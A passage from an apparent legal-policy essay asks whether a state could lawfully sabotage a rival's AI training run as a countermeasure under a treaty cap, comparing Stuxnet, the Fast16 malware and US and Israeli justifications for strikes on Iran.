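Neither letter mentions countermeasures, and neither government could have relied on them, because countermeasures may not involve force and bombing is force. Much of the content would still fit a plea of countermeasures. Israel cited a finding by the IAEA's board, made the day before its attack, that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. The United States complained that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith. The governments presented the breach and the failed talks as evidence of a threat. The United States said its objective was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, which goes well beyond inducing Iran to suspend enrichment.

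In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), Iran replied that the Charter allows self-defence only if an armed attack occurs. Several members of the Security Council, including China and Russia, also doubted that the American strikes were lawful. Roscini had argued years earlier that self-defence could not justify Stuxnet either, because making or acquiring a nuclear weapon is not in itself an armed attack.

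The United States claimed self-defence again after it began new combat operations against Iran on 28 February 2026. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) called them the latest stage of an ongoing armed conflict. A state like A cannot use that argument because it is at peace with its rival. The operations also give A no precedent in which a government openly defended an attack on a feared technology as a countermeasure.

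### From centrifuges to a training run

Fast16, a less famous piece of malware, resembles sabotage of a training run more closely than Stuxnet does. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, reports that researchers have reconstructed the program, which silently altered the results of high-precision calculations. He thinks that a state, probably the United States, almost certainly built it, and that its creators used it against Iran years before Stuxnet. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* adds that it was built to corrupt simulations central to designing a nuclear weapon, and that parts of it may date from 2005.

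Fast16 produced wrong answers, which don't break machinery by themselves, so the argument that it was a use of force is weaker than for Stuxnet, unless someone relied on the answers and equipment failed as a result. If Iran was running such simulations, that work was closer to "manufacture" in Roscini's narrow sense than enriching uranium was. But Fast16 became public only some twenty years after its earliest parts may have been written. A scientist who trusts a false result doesn't know that another state objects to the work, and neither does a laboratory whose model has been secretly corrupted.

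The comparison with AI is weakest on the legal background. The table compares Iran in 2009 with State B and with a real AI laboratory at the end of 2026.

| | Iran in 2009 | State B in the example | A real laboratory in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule limiting the work | A treaty, a safeguards agreement and Security Council resolutions | A treaty cap on training runs | No treaty cap in force |
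| Who could claim to be injured | Disputed | A | Nobody, without some other breach |
| Who checks | International inspectors | A's intelligence services | No international inspectorate |
| Demands before the sabotage | Five Council resolutions in three years | None | None based on a cap |

The understandings on AI that the United States and China reached in 2026 include no published limit on training runs and no inspection system. A saboteur targeting a real laboratory would therefore usually fail to meet the first condition, because AI research is rarely a wrongful act, as Corn and Jensen concluded.

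A is in a better position than the United States or Israel in one respect: A and B are the only parties to their treaty and have identical duties under it, so there is no dispute about who was injured. But A has a weaker case on the requirement to demand compliance first, because B has heard nothing, whereas Iran had known for three years what the Security Council wanted it to stop.

Inspections also matter for proof. Inspectors counted the centrifuges every quarter, yet outsiders could not establish how many of them Stuxnet had broken. No inspector counts B's checkpoints or measures its computation, so A would have to prove both the breach and the extent of the damage from its own secret intelligence, and B could dispute every figure.

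Recent events in Iran also suggest that attacks can weaken a treaty. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). In November Iran told the agency that discussions on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of military attack, though it said it was committed to resuming its safeguards obligations when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The same month, Iran's Assembly of Experts called for a review of whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (刁 and 沙达提, *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*, Xinhua, 2026).

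Iran was reacting to open war, so its reaction is weak evidence of how a government would respond to discovering sabotage. But B could also decide that a cap its rival enforces by sabotage is not worth keeping. If B lawfully withdrew, its later runs would not be breaches, so A could no longer take countermeasures against them.
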